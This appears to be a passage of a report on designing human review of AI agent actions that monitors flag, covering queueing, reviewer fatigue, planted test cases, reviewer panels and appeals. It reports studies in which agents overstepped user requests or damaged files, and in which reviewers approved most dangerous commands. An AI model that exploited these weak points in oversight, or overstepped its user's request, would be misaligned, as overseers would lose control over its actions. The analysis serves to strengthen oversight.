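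The most suspicious flags often belong at the back of a block-by-default queue, but not always, because B varies too. A blocked payment due within the hour may deserve an early look even if it seems fairly suspicious. Review time also varies, so when time is the scarce resource, the company should rank flags by value per minute of review. A ten-minute investigation then has to be worth twenty times as much as a half-minute check to rank equally.

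The hardest input to obtain is p. A monitor's score of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm, and a verdict without a score is even less informative. The company can estimate p from how often similar flagged actions turned out to be harmful, if people reviewed enough of them. Under block-by-default, an appeal from the affected user may be further evidence that the blocked action was harmless.

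### Queues and deadlines

The formulas assume that the reviewer gets to the flag in time to prevent harm. Reviews can come too late because flags arrive unevenly and reviewers go home. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem for social media platforms and cites a figure of 60 billion Facebook posts a month for about 15,000 reviewers.

In this model, an AI system keeps or removes each new post, decides whether to add it to the review queue, and picks the next post for a reviewer. The system has data on each post's type and how harmful posts of that type tend to be, while a reviewer sees how harmful the particular post is. Each post has a lifetime, after which nobody looks at it. A wrong decision does damage in every period until a reviewer corrects it or the lifetime ends, so the end of the lifetime is the deadline for a useful review.

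Lykouris and Weng show that it fails either to let the AI system decide every post alone or to send every post to a human. In their example, one post arrives in every period, and the only reviewer finishes a review every two periods on average. If the AI system decides everything, the reviewer sits idle. If it sends every post to the reviewer, the queue grows by about half a post per period until new posts expire before they are reviewed. A fixed threshold on suspicion can fail as badly as having no review at all, because every post that arrives over a long stretch may fall just below it.

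Their alternative makes admission depend on the length of the queue. The system adds a post when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the expected loss per period if the AI system's own decision stands, ℓ is the post's lifetime, Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β is a constant that sets how readily the system adds posts. The left side measures what a review could save, and the right side measures how much one more post would delay the others. When a reviewer becomes free, the system turns to the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and takes the oldest post of that type.

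One of their simulations had two types of post, one usually benign and the other close to the borderline between benign and harmful. With a lifetime of 500 periods and the standard value of β, the rule admits borderline posts until six are waiting, but stops at two for the usually benign type. Both types get reviewed in quiet periods, and when the queue fills in busy ones, the rule turns posts away without anyone having to change a threshold.

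Lykouris and Weng measure a policy by its regret, which is its average loss minus that of an idealised policy with the same reviewers. The regret of the two simple policies can grow in proportion to the maximum lifetime, while the regret of the queue-based rule grows at most with the square root of the maximum lifetime. They also prove that no policy in a broad class can improve on square-root growth.

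The simulation alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000. On average, they could handle roughly 0.38 posts per period, while 0.6 arrived. The queue-based rule's regret stayed close to zero at every lifetime tested, from 50 to 500 periods, while the other five policies' regret generally rose in proportion to the lifetime. One of those five adjusted its admissions to the current arrival rate and number of reviewers, but not to the number of posts waiting. So a company that plans its reviews around expected workloads could still lose much of their value if it doesn't watch the queue.

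If all types of post are equally variable, the borderline ones gain most from review. The value formulas are consistent with this when the company can choose the default separately for each flag. It should allow an action when pL is less than (1 − p)B and block it otherwise, so the loss without review is the smaller of the two. A perfect reviewer would save that amount, which is largest where the two are equal, at p = B ÷ (B + L). With L at 50 and B at 1, the most valuable flags to review have about a 2% chance of being harmful. On such a flag, a careful reviewer is worth about 0.88 of a wrongful block, and the reviewer who recognises 13.6% of harm is worth about 0.08, which may be less than the value of half a minute of their time.

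These results need some care when applied to agents. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers never err and that harm builds up steadily while a post is visible. But a deletion does all its damage at once, so under allow-by-default a reviewer can prevent it only before the command runs. Lykouris and Weng's model is closer to block-by-default, where the harm from a stalled task grows steadily until the agent finds another way or the user gives up.

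Lykouris and Weng also found that when the harmfulness of each type is unknown and must be learned from reviews, a rule that considers only the benefit of the current review may never send some types to reviewers. In one simulation, 95% of video posts were harmful, but text posts always had the longer queue, so reviewers never saw a video and the system kept all of them. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving one priority place in the queue for a post whose type was still uncertain. Random audits can serve a similar purpose. In one set of tests in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% reduced the share of cases needing human review from 27.0% to 23.2%.

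### Matching cases to reviewers

So far this section has treated h and k as the same for every reviewer. In practice, an engineer on the project can tell at once whether anyone needs a remote branch, but a colleague from another team can't. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DeCCaF for deciding who should get each case when everyone's time is limited.

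DeCCaF was tested on synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A monitor flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF distributed them among nine simulated analysts and an automated classifier, each with a limit on how many it could take. The analysts tended to misjudge different kinds of application. DeCCaF learned these differences from past cases each decided by a single analyst, the kind of record a real review team would have.

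The method first uses a model to estimate the chance that each analyst would decide each flag correctly, giving more weight to the more serious kind of error. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once to maximize the total of these estimates without exceeding any analyst's limit.

Assigning the batch together matters because the best reviewer for one case may be more useful on another. Suppose reviewer A would judge a flagged deletion correctly 95% of the time and reviewer B 90%, while for a flagged payment A would be right 90% of the time and B 60%. Each has time for one case. If the deletion arrives first and goes to A, B gets the payment, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving the deletion to B and the payment to A raises it to 1.80.

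Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it did significantly better than an existing method that sends each case to the most suitable analyst with time left. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. In that scenario and one other, a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a wrongful rejection, and the model's predictions of which decisions an analyst would get right were worse than chance. Matching cases to particular reviewers is therefore worthwhile only if a company can predict its reviewers' mistakes.

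The experiments also included a policy of rejecting every flagged application, which is block-by-default with no review. When a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a wrongful rejection, DeCCaF's costs were 18% lower than that policy's (in the scenarios with fewer flags). When a missed fraud cost only 3.5 times as much, they were 57% lower, although the classifier alone achieved much of that saving. This matches the value formula, in which a review under block-by-default is worth more when wrongful blocks are costly relative to missed harm.

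Giving the best analyst the hardest cases lowers that analyst's measured accuracy, which may lead a manager to underrate them. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data for the model. They note that human behaviour may change over time, but their simulated analysts did not become less accurate during the day.

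## How reliable human reviewers are as the queue grows

The simulated analysts in the fraud experiments were as accurate at the end of the day as at the start, but real reviewers may not be. The most direct evidence about reviewing agents' actions comes from the August 2026 study in which Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor and had them work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew this was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show an obviously dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

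Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's monitor blocked the same commands at a steady rate.

Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed 6 that people refused. The other cells can be calculated by subtracting these figures from the totals.

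| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting either the tester or the monitor stop a command catches only 6 more commands than the monitor alone, which raises detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers could overrule the monitor and released everything they had approved, only 137 commands (13.0%) would stay blocked. This estimate is pessimistic, because people will probably look harder at a command they know a monitor has flagged than at a routine prompt.

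The study's main limit as a guide to an escalation ladder is that the testers were handling routine approvals, not a queue of flagged cases. The project was artificial, so they had little to lose if it went wrong. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it gives no figure for how often testers refused harmless commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

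Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically.

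Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Part of the gap must come from the difference in the questions, since a user can reject a safe plan because they want something else. But the gap also suggests that people engage more when they have a view on the decision.

### When more escalation lets more harm through

Emre Turan, in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what declining attention does to a ladder. The imaginary reviewer is perfect up to a capacity of C cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case until it reaches a floor of 20%. For the case at position ℓ in the queue:

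chance of catching a dangerous action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches a dangerous action 100% of the time if it is 25th in the queue, 60% if it is 45th, and 20% if it is 65th or later.

Turan had an AI monitor score 125 agent actions and sent those that scored above a threshold to this reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because the monitor never escalated it or because the tired reviewer approved it. Turan then varied the threshold to find which escalation rate let the least danger through.

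| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation of reviewer fatigue, sending everything to the reviewer is worse than sending about two thirds at every capacity. Turan chose the fatigue formula without fitting it to human data, and acknowledges that the result follows from that choice.

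The result also depends on a monitor that can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. Suppose one person with a capacity of 25 does all 100 of the company's daily reviews, and 10 harmful actions are spread evenly through them. The formula gives an average reliability of 55.6%, so the reviewer catches 5.6 of the 10. Dropping half the cases at random raises average reliability to 87%, but only five harmful actions remain in the queue and the reviewer catches 4.4. If the 50 dropped cases are all harmless, all 10 harmful actions stay in the queue and the reviewer catches 8.7. Two people splitting the original 100 cases would also catch 8.7, with no improvement in the monitor.

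The results from Anthropic's testers moved in the same direction as Turan's curve but were lower. Even early in a session, their 17% was below the minimum Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer.

A shorter queue doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the 7. Another group blocked 53.9%, even though an AI model had let 8 of the permitted actions through and left them only 10 to review, including all 7 that overstepped. Eighteen prompts took under two and a half minutes on average, which is probably too short for fatigue to matter. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm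 a flight, and people may have approved it because they liked the idea.

### When reviewers disagree

So far "dangerous" has had one meaning, but reviewers can differ over what it covers. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden, in three personas: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa adjusts raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

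kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. For example, if two reviewers would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree about 71% of the time.

The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Turan gave the personas different attitudes to risk, so some of this disagreement was built in, and human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did. Yan found much higher agreement (kappa = 0.89) among three human annotators who classified software tools by whether they handle sensitive data and whether they affect other people or money, but this task didn't require the annotators to decide how much risk to accept.

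A third reviewer can help settle a disagreement if one of the first two overlooked a fact. But if they disagree about how much risk the company should take, adding reviewers only changes whose preference is followed. A written rule about which risks are acceptable would settle such cases using less reviewer time.

### Why people miss rare things

Anthropic's testers may have gotten worse because of fatigue, but also because they had learned after 50 harmless prompts that dangerous ones are rare. Psychologists have studied how rarity affects visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

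*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It separated people's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from other things, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting a target. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but sensitivity did not reliably change. Professional searchers did not reliably differ from novices in either respect.

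Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished and that the true average shift is smaller. The direction of the shift is consistent, however. If rarity mainly makes people reluctant to report a target, encouraging them to report more will catch more targets but usually cause more false alarms too.

The rarity of each kind of target matters, as well as the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from about 200 million rounds of a phone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of rounds, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Part of this gap may exist because some of the rare items were harder to see. Still, a reviewer who often sees bad deletions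 could be poor at spotting a kind of data leak that happens once a year.

None of these people were reading commands, so the effect may be a different size for reviewers who do. If a similar effect does occur, a monitor helps reviewers by making harmful actions more common among those they see. One in 2,000 actions in the company's full traffic is harmful, compared with about one in 11 flagged actions.

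Block-by-default works against this because the best flags to review are the ones most likely to be harmless, so reviewers mostly see actions that are rarely harmful. Under the costs assumed earlier, a reviewer who misses 5% of harmful actions is worth using on flags with up to a 27.5% chance of harm. If the rarity of harm raised the miss rate to 30%, that limit would fall to about 6%.

### Planting test cases

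Adding targets is one way to counter their rarity. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a study in which airport screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags. Banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at finding them in that set, and stayed better in the fifth, when they were scarce again.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets through the work instead. Students searched for a letter T among Ls. One condition mixed 50 planted cases, each with a known target, into 250 real cases, and the screen showed where the target was after each planted case. The students found more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection of real targets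 rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

The benefit didn't extend to targets that never appeared in the planted cases. When all the planted cases contained a T, students got no better at finding an O. Eye tracking suggested this was because planted cases drew people's eyes towards things that resembled the planted target, without making them inspect more items. So planting harmful deletions might not help a reviewer notice a leak.

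Feedback needs some care. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the right answer after every case was associated with a larger shift in their criterion, probably because it keeps confirming that targets are rare. Feedback on planted cases instead suggests that targets are common. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted cases help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the improvement.

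Planted cases also use up reviews. In the experiment that reached 75.6%, they made up a quarter of the cases. If the company gave a quarter of its 100 daily reviews to planted cases and got the same improvement, its reviewers would catch about 5.3 harmful actions a day among the 75 real flags. Without planted cases, at 68.0%, they would catch about 6.4 among 100 real flags. When there are more flags than reviews, planting that many cases therefore means reviewers catch fewer harmful actions overall.

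A much smaller number of planted cases is enough to measure reviewers. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training. Five planted cases a day would give the company 100 in 20 working days. If its reviewers caught 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 71% to 87%. This would replace a guess about the reviewers' skill with a measurement, at least for the kinds of harm the company planted. As in Anthropic's study, planted actions must not run even if a reviewer approves them.

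### One reviewer or several

A company could also give each case to more than one person. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared this with planted cases at equal workload. In one arrangement, two students searched each image independently and another settled disagreements, as in breast screening in Victoria, Australia. In the other, one student searched each image and used the time saved to search planted cases, and further students checked whatever that student had marked. When targets were hard to distinguish from the background, planted cases probably led to more detections, but false alarms almost tripled and sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from non-targets) was no better. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

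Two reviewers, like two monitors, may make the same mistakes. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which, if one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether pairing searchers reduces the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

It may be better to give one person more time and information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 agent requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary short prompt refused 45.0% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16.3 seconds. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and an organised account of what the action would do refused 75.8% and took a median of 33.2 seconds.

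The table uses these results to estimate how well panels would perform if their members' errors were independent. "Quick" reviewers see the short prompt, and "informed" reviewers see the organised account.

| Arrangement | Reviewer time per case | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quick reviewer | 16 s | 45% | 8% |
| Two quick reviewers, either can refuse | 33 s | 70% | 16% |
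| Three quick reviewers, majority decides | 49 s | 43% | 2% |
| One informed reviewer | 33 s | 76% | 14% |
| Three informed reviewers, majority decides | 100 s | 85% | 5% |

One informed reviewer takes as much time as two quick ones and does better on both measures. The pair's 70% is also optimistic. If the correlation between their misses were 0.5, they would refuse only 57% of unsafe requests. A majority vote among quick reviewers catches fewer unsafe requests than one of them alone, because these reviewers approve an unsafe request more often than not and voting amplifies what most of them tend to do. Voting helps informed reviewers but takes three times as much reviewer time. Calling the third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same decisions and would reduce the time to about 75 seconds per case at the company's 9.4% rate of harm.

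Informed reviews take longer, so one person could complete about 108 of them in an hour, compared with about 221 quick reviews. Under allow-by-default, with 9.4% of flags harmful, an hour of quick reviews would catch about 9.3 harmful actions and an hour of informed reviews about 7.7, so quick reviews are better as long as plenty of flags are waiting. Under block-by-default, the better choice depends on how likely the flagged actions are to be harmful. With the costs assumed earlier, an hour of quick reviews is worth slightly more when flags have a 2% chance of harm. At 3%, an hour of informed reviews is worth more than three times as much, because the quick reviewer releases over half the harmful actions.

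These estimates come from groups of 20 volunteers, and every other request they saw was unsafe. Detection would probably be lower in a real queue, and nobody has measured whether quick and informed reviewers would lose accuracy at the same rate.

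## Why allowing appeals can find errors cheaply

The company needs a way to tell which of its 441 daily flags deserve an informed review, and its monitor gives no score to rank them by. When a block stalls people's work, they may have more information about it than the monitor had, and the right to appeal gives them a reason to share it.

### Using what the losing party knows

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asks why legal systems let the loser of a case appeal instead of spending more on better trials. Shavell answers that losers have information about whether the first court made a mistake. If mostly wronged parties appeal, the higher court hears only a fraction of cases, and that fraction contains most of the errors. Better trials cost more in every case, including those the court would have decided correctly anyway. The losers' information also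 explains why they hold the right to start a review, since a higher court choosing its own cases wouldn't know which decisions were likely to be wrong.

For this to work, wronged parties must find an appeal worthwhile and other losers must not. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, states the condition. Let Rc be what a loser can expect to gain from appealing if the first decision was an error, Rn what they can expect to gain if it was correct, and c their cost of appealing. Rc is larger because the higher court is more likely to reverse an error. Only wronged parties appeal when

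Rc > c > Rn

Economists call this outcome "separation". Setting the terms of appeal to produce it is a form of screening. If appealing is so cheap that Rn exceeds c, every loser appeals, but the court can add a fee f so that Rc > c + f > Rn. If appealing is so expensive that nobody does it, a subsidy s can make Rc > c − s > Rn.

Suppose a user loses 30 minutes of work to each block, and the careful reviewer from earlier releases 95% of harmless actions and 5% of harmful ones. If users value a release equally in both cases, an appeal saves them 28.5 minutes on average when the action was harmless and 1.5 minutes when it was harmful. Users will therefore appeal both kinds of block if an appeal takes one minute to write, but only blocks of harmless actions if it takes five.

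If one court decision in ten is wrong, perfect separation, where only wrong decisions are appealed, would cut the higher court's caseload to a tenth of all decisions. The company would save a much smaller share of its reviews. About 400 of its 441 flags are false alarms, so if it blocks every flagged action by default, 91% of its blocks are errors, and perfect separation would spare reviewers only the other 9%.

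Removing that 9% would still be valuable, because reviewers can't release harmful actions they never see. When the reviewer who recognises only 13.6% of harm checked 100 random flags, the company ended up worse off by the equivalent of 320 wrongful blocks. If the same reviewer instead received 100 appeals that all concerned harmless actions, the company would be better off by the equivalent of 95. For the careful reviewer, the gain would rise from about 63 to 95.

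Appeals can also reveal how much a block disrupts a user's work. A coding agent usually finds another way to do the task after a wrongful block, so a user who bothers to appeal has probably lost more than most blocked users.

### When reviewers read something into an appeal

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objects that separation undermines itself. If only wronged parties appeal, a judge who knows this can reverse every appealed decision without studying the case. Losers who were rightly decided against would then appeal too, since they would also be sure to win. The two groups' chances of reversal, Rn and Rc, would be equal, so no appeal cost could lie between them and separate the groups.

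Shavell had anticipated this in 1995 and proposed that the rules of procedure should forbid judges from making the inference. Schwartz answered that ignoring it is "not subgame perfect", meaning that once an appeal arrives, a rational judge would do better to use the information than to obey the rule. Shavell replied that the civil procedure teachers he had asked agreed that it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason for a decision, and that doing so might even be grounds for reversal.

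A company can give its reviewers the same rule, but they may find it hard to follow. In the visual search studies, people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. If separation works well, harmful actions will be rare among appeals, so reviewers may start releasing almost everything without meaning to. The company could check for this by planting a few appeals for harmful actions.

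Schwartz also argues that Shavell underrates improving trials as an alternative. Shavell's model lets losers choose whether to appeal, but treats the set of cases that reach trial as fixed. That assumption matters less for a monitor, which has to judge every action that reaches it.

*Appealing judgments* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2000) shows that appeals can be informative even when courts draw inferences from the decision to appeal. In its model, a defendant has lost at trial, and the appeal depends on how broadly a law applies. A supreme court knows the right answer, while the defendant and the appeals court each have only an imperfect indication of it. The defendant appeals if their indication is favourable enough. The appeals court can therefore infer from an appeal that the defendant's indication was at least that favourable, and it combines this with its own research. The inference shifts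 the court's estimate without settling the case, so a defendant with a weak case can still expect to lose.

The weakest case worth appealing is the one where the defendant expects to break even. If the defendant owes an award A and an appeal costs C, this happens when

chance of reversal = C ÷ A

If the award is $100,000 and an appeal costs $20,000, a defendant will appeal when the chance of reversal is at least 20%. If the cost doubles, the minimum rises to 40% and some defendants with weaker cases no longer appeal. The court then expects the remaining appeals to be stronger and becomes more likely to reverse them. A larger award has the opposite effect, because it attracts weaker cases and makes the court more sceptical of all appeals, including strong ones.

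Daughety and Reinganum also show that the decision to appeal reveals nothing if the appeals court has no information of its own. The court would then have to treat all appeals of the same kind of case alike. If it reversed the original decisions, every such defendant would appeal, and if it upheld them, nobody would. An escalation ladder therefore needs a higher reviewer who can check the appellant's account, for example by looking at who last used a branch or running the command in an isolated copy.

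### A first look before a full appeal

Courts can also take a brief first look at a case before deciding whether to hear a full appeal, a practice called discretionary review. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) compares this with going straight to a full appeal. In its example, a full appeal costs $100,000 in total, a first look costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The appellant starts with an estimate q of the chance of reversal. The first look then indicates that a full appeal would have either a 90% or a 10% chance of success.

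After good news, a full appeal is worth 0.9 × $250,000 − $100,000 = $125,000. After bad news it is worth 0.1 × $250,000 − $100,000 = −$75,000, so the case should end. The two possible results of the first look must average out to q, which makes the chance of good news (q − 0.1) ÷ 0.8. Therefore:

value of a first look = $125,000 × (q − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 − $20,000

value of going straight to a full appeal = $250,000 × q − $100,000

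A first look breaks even at q = 0.1 + 0.8 × 20,000 ÷ 125,000, or 22.8%. Compared with a direct appeal, it avoids a $75,000 loss whenever the news is bad. The chance of bad news is (0.9 − q) ÷ 0.8, so the expected saving equals the first look's $20,000 cost at q = 68.7%. Above that, bad news is too unlikely to justify a first look.

| Initial chance of reversal | Value of a first look | Value of a direct appeal | Best course |
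|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$12,188 | −$62,500 | End the case |
| 30% | $11,250 | −$25,000 | First look |
| 50% | $42,500 | $25,000 | First look |
| 80% | $89,375 | $100,000 | Direct appeal |

If direct appeal were the only option, it would be worthwhile only when q is above 40%. First looks therefore make review worthwhile for cases between 23% and 40%, and save money on those between 40% and 69%. Shavell would let appellants choose the route, because at first only they have an estimate of q. As far as Shavell knows, no legal system offers both routes at the same level.

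The thresholds depend only on the ratios between the three amounts, so they also work in reviewer minutes. If $10,000 stands for one minute, a full review takes 10 minutes, a first look takes 2, and a correct release is worth 25 minutes of a reviewer's time. The company should still refuse appeals with less than a 23% chance of success, give those between 23% and 69% a first look, and send the rest straight to full review. For a first look of D minutes, a full review of F minutes and a release worth V minutes, the formulas become:

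lower threshold = 0.1 + 0.8 × D ÷ (0.9 × V − F)

upper threshold = 0.9 − 0.8 × D ÷ (F − 0.1 × V)

A 30-second first look would be best for appeals with a 13% to 85% chance of success. A four-minute look would be best only for those with a 36% to 47% chance, and a look longer than about 4.7 minutes would never be worthwhile.

When the review queue is full, the thresholds also have to account for the other cases the reviewer could be handling. If each minute spent on an appeal means giving up 1.5 minutes' worth of benefit on another case, a full review counts as 15 minutes and a first look as 3. The range for first looks then shifts to between 42% and 71%, so the company should turn away many more weak appeals.

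Shavell's first look is very informative because it moves the chance of reversal to either 10% or 90%. If it moved the chance only to 40% or 60%, it would never be worth two minutes, because a full review would break even at 40% and skipping it would avoid no loss. A company should check how well its first looks predict the results of full reviews before relying on them.

First looks would also do little for appeals against the company's monitor, because a careful reviewer would release about 87% of the actions the monitor blocked, well above the upper threshold, even if users appealed at random. First looks would be more useful at a higher level of review, where earlier reviewers have already corrected most of the mistakes.

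### When appellants pay only part of the cost

In Shavell's example, an appeal costs $100,000, of which the appellant pays $40,000 and the opposing party and the court pay $30,000 each. If a reversal is worth $250,000 to both the appellant and society, the appellant benefits from appealing when the chance of success exceeds 16%, but society benefits only when it exceeds 40%. At 20%, for example, the expected gain is $50,000, which is more than the appellant spends but less than the total cost. A $60,000 fee would remove the difference by raising the appellant's cost to $100,000.

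The gap could be much wider in software. If a user can spend ten seconds requesting a release worth 25 minutes to them, they gain by asking whenever the chance of success is above 0.7%. The ten-minute review that follows is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%. The next section examines whether fees or quotas keep out weak appeals in practice.

Users can also appeal too rarely. A successful appeal that leads the company to correct the monitor's instructions spares other users the same wrongful block, but the person who appealed gets nothing for that. Shavell suggests paying appellants the difference between a reversal's value to society and its value to them, but acknowledges that authorities may struggle to work out that difference.

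Hylton and Kim (2026) find in *The Economics of Appeals* that appeals do little to correct errors if parties are pessimistic enough about winning. In their model of civil cases, plaintiffs are reluctant to appeal, while defendants lean towards it. A company that gets few appeals therefore can't assume that its monitor rarely makes mistakes.

### How the threat of appeal changes the first decision

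Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that appeals can prevent errors as well as correct them. In the basic model, an adjudicator chooses an award, either of two opposing parties can pay to appeal, and the appeals court always sets the correct amount. Suppose that amount is $50,000 and an appeal costs each side $5,000. The claimant will appeal any award below $45,000, and the other party will appeal any above $55,000. An adjudicator who would prefer to award $80,000 therefore awards only $55,000, and nobody appeals.

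The threat of appeal costs nothing here, whereas an overseer who relies on random audits has to pay for some of them whatever the adjudicator does. Shavell describes appeals as monitoring "from below by an informed party", while an auditor starts without that party's information. But audits can lead an adjudicator to make the correct decision if the expected penalty is large enough, whereas the threat of appeal still allows errors too small to justify the cost of appealing. If adjudicators can't predict who will appeal, some appeals do take place, and the process may cost more than it is worth.

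With several levels of appeal, an uncorrected error can be as large as the combined burden of appealing at every level. If appeals at three levels take a user 1, 5 and 20 minutes, errors worth up to 26 minutes of the user's time could go uncorrected.

The threat also works in only one direction if only one party can appeal. In Shavell's example, a claimant for social security benefits may appeal an award that is too low but won't appeal one that is too high. Similarly, if only users can appeal a monitor's decisions, they will mostly contest blocks. The threat affects the engineers who adjust the monitor, because they, unlike the monitor, have reputations to protect. If reversed blocks are the only mistakes they hear about, they may make the monitor more lenient without noticing how many more harmful actions it lets through.

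First looks can weaken the threat of appeal too. In another of Shavell's examples, the correct decision is 10 and the adjudicator would prefer 2. With a full right of appeal, the adjudicator chooses 8. When the appeals court can decline to hear cases, the adjudicator chooses about 6.5, because the court won't spend resources correcting small errors. So the first looks that save resources in Shavell's 2010 analysis may also lead to worse first decisions.

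When the first reviewer is a person, such as an engineer on duty, appeals can also change how hard they work. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, consider a judge who dislikes both wrong outcomes and being overruled. Let H be how much an uncorrected error bothers the judge, z how much a reversal does, and q the chance that an appeal corrects an error. If wronged parties always appeal and nobody else does, then:

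judge's expected loss from an error = (1 − q) × H + q × z

Without appeals, the loss would be H, so appeals make the judge more careful only if z is larger than H, leaving aside the model's effects on crime. If H is 10, z is 4 and q is 80%, appeals reduce the expected loss from 10 to 5.2, which gives the judge less reason to make an effort. If z were 15, appeals would raise the expected loss to 14.

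*Judicial effort and the appeal system* (Feess and Sarel, 2015) shows that the result also depends on whether the first judge's work helps the second. Suppose every case goes to appeal and the higher court is right 95% of the time, whatever the first judge did. Raising the first judge's accuracy from 80% to 90% would then not make the final decisions any more accurate. But if the higher court relies on facts that the first judge gathered, careful work by the first judge improves both decisions. In the paper's model, all judges work harder under an appeals system if extra effort improves the higher court's accuracy at least as much as their own. Otherwise, only judges who care enough about their reputation work harder.

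*Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (Feess and Sarel, 2018), the published version of this work, reports evidence from a laboratory experiment that both reputation and the effect of effort on the appeal matter. A company could apply this by having the first reviewer record what they checked and found, so that the next reviewer can build on it.

Evidence from courts is consistent with judges responding to the threat of appeal. *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?* (Berlemann and Christmann, 2016) used case records from a German trial court and found that easily observed features of a case predicted the probability of an appeal. After allowing for complexity, it found that judges tended to put in less effort when an appeal looked unlikely. In a formal model by Hubert, appeals driven by litigants can favour the better-resourced side when judges strongly dislike reversals.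 Reviewers may likewise be less careful with users who they know never complain.

### Who should hold the right to appeal

Shavell suggests that something like an appeals process could check anyone who acts on another's behalf, if some third party knows what was done, can report it credibly and has a motive to do so. For an AI agent, the candidates for this role are the agent itself, its user, and outsiders the action affects.

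| Possible appellant | What it knows | What it is trying to achieve | Errors it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | What it found while working and why it chose the action | Completing the task | Wrongful blocks |
| User | What the request meant | Getting the task done without damage to their own work | Wrongful blocks, and some wrongful passes |
| Affected third party | Whether they still need what is at risk | Avoiding harm to themselves | Wrongful passes, if they find out in time |

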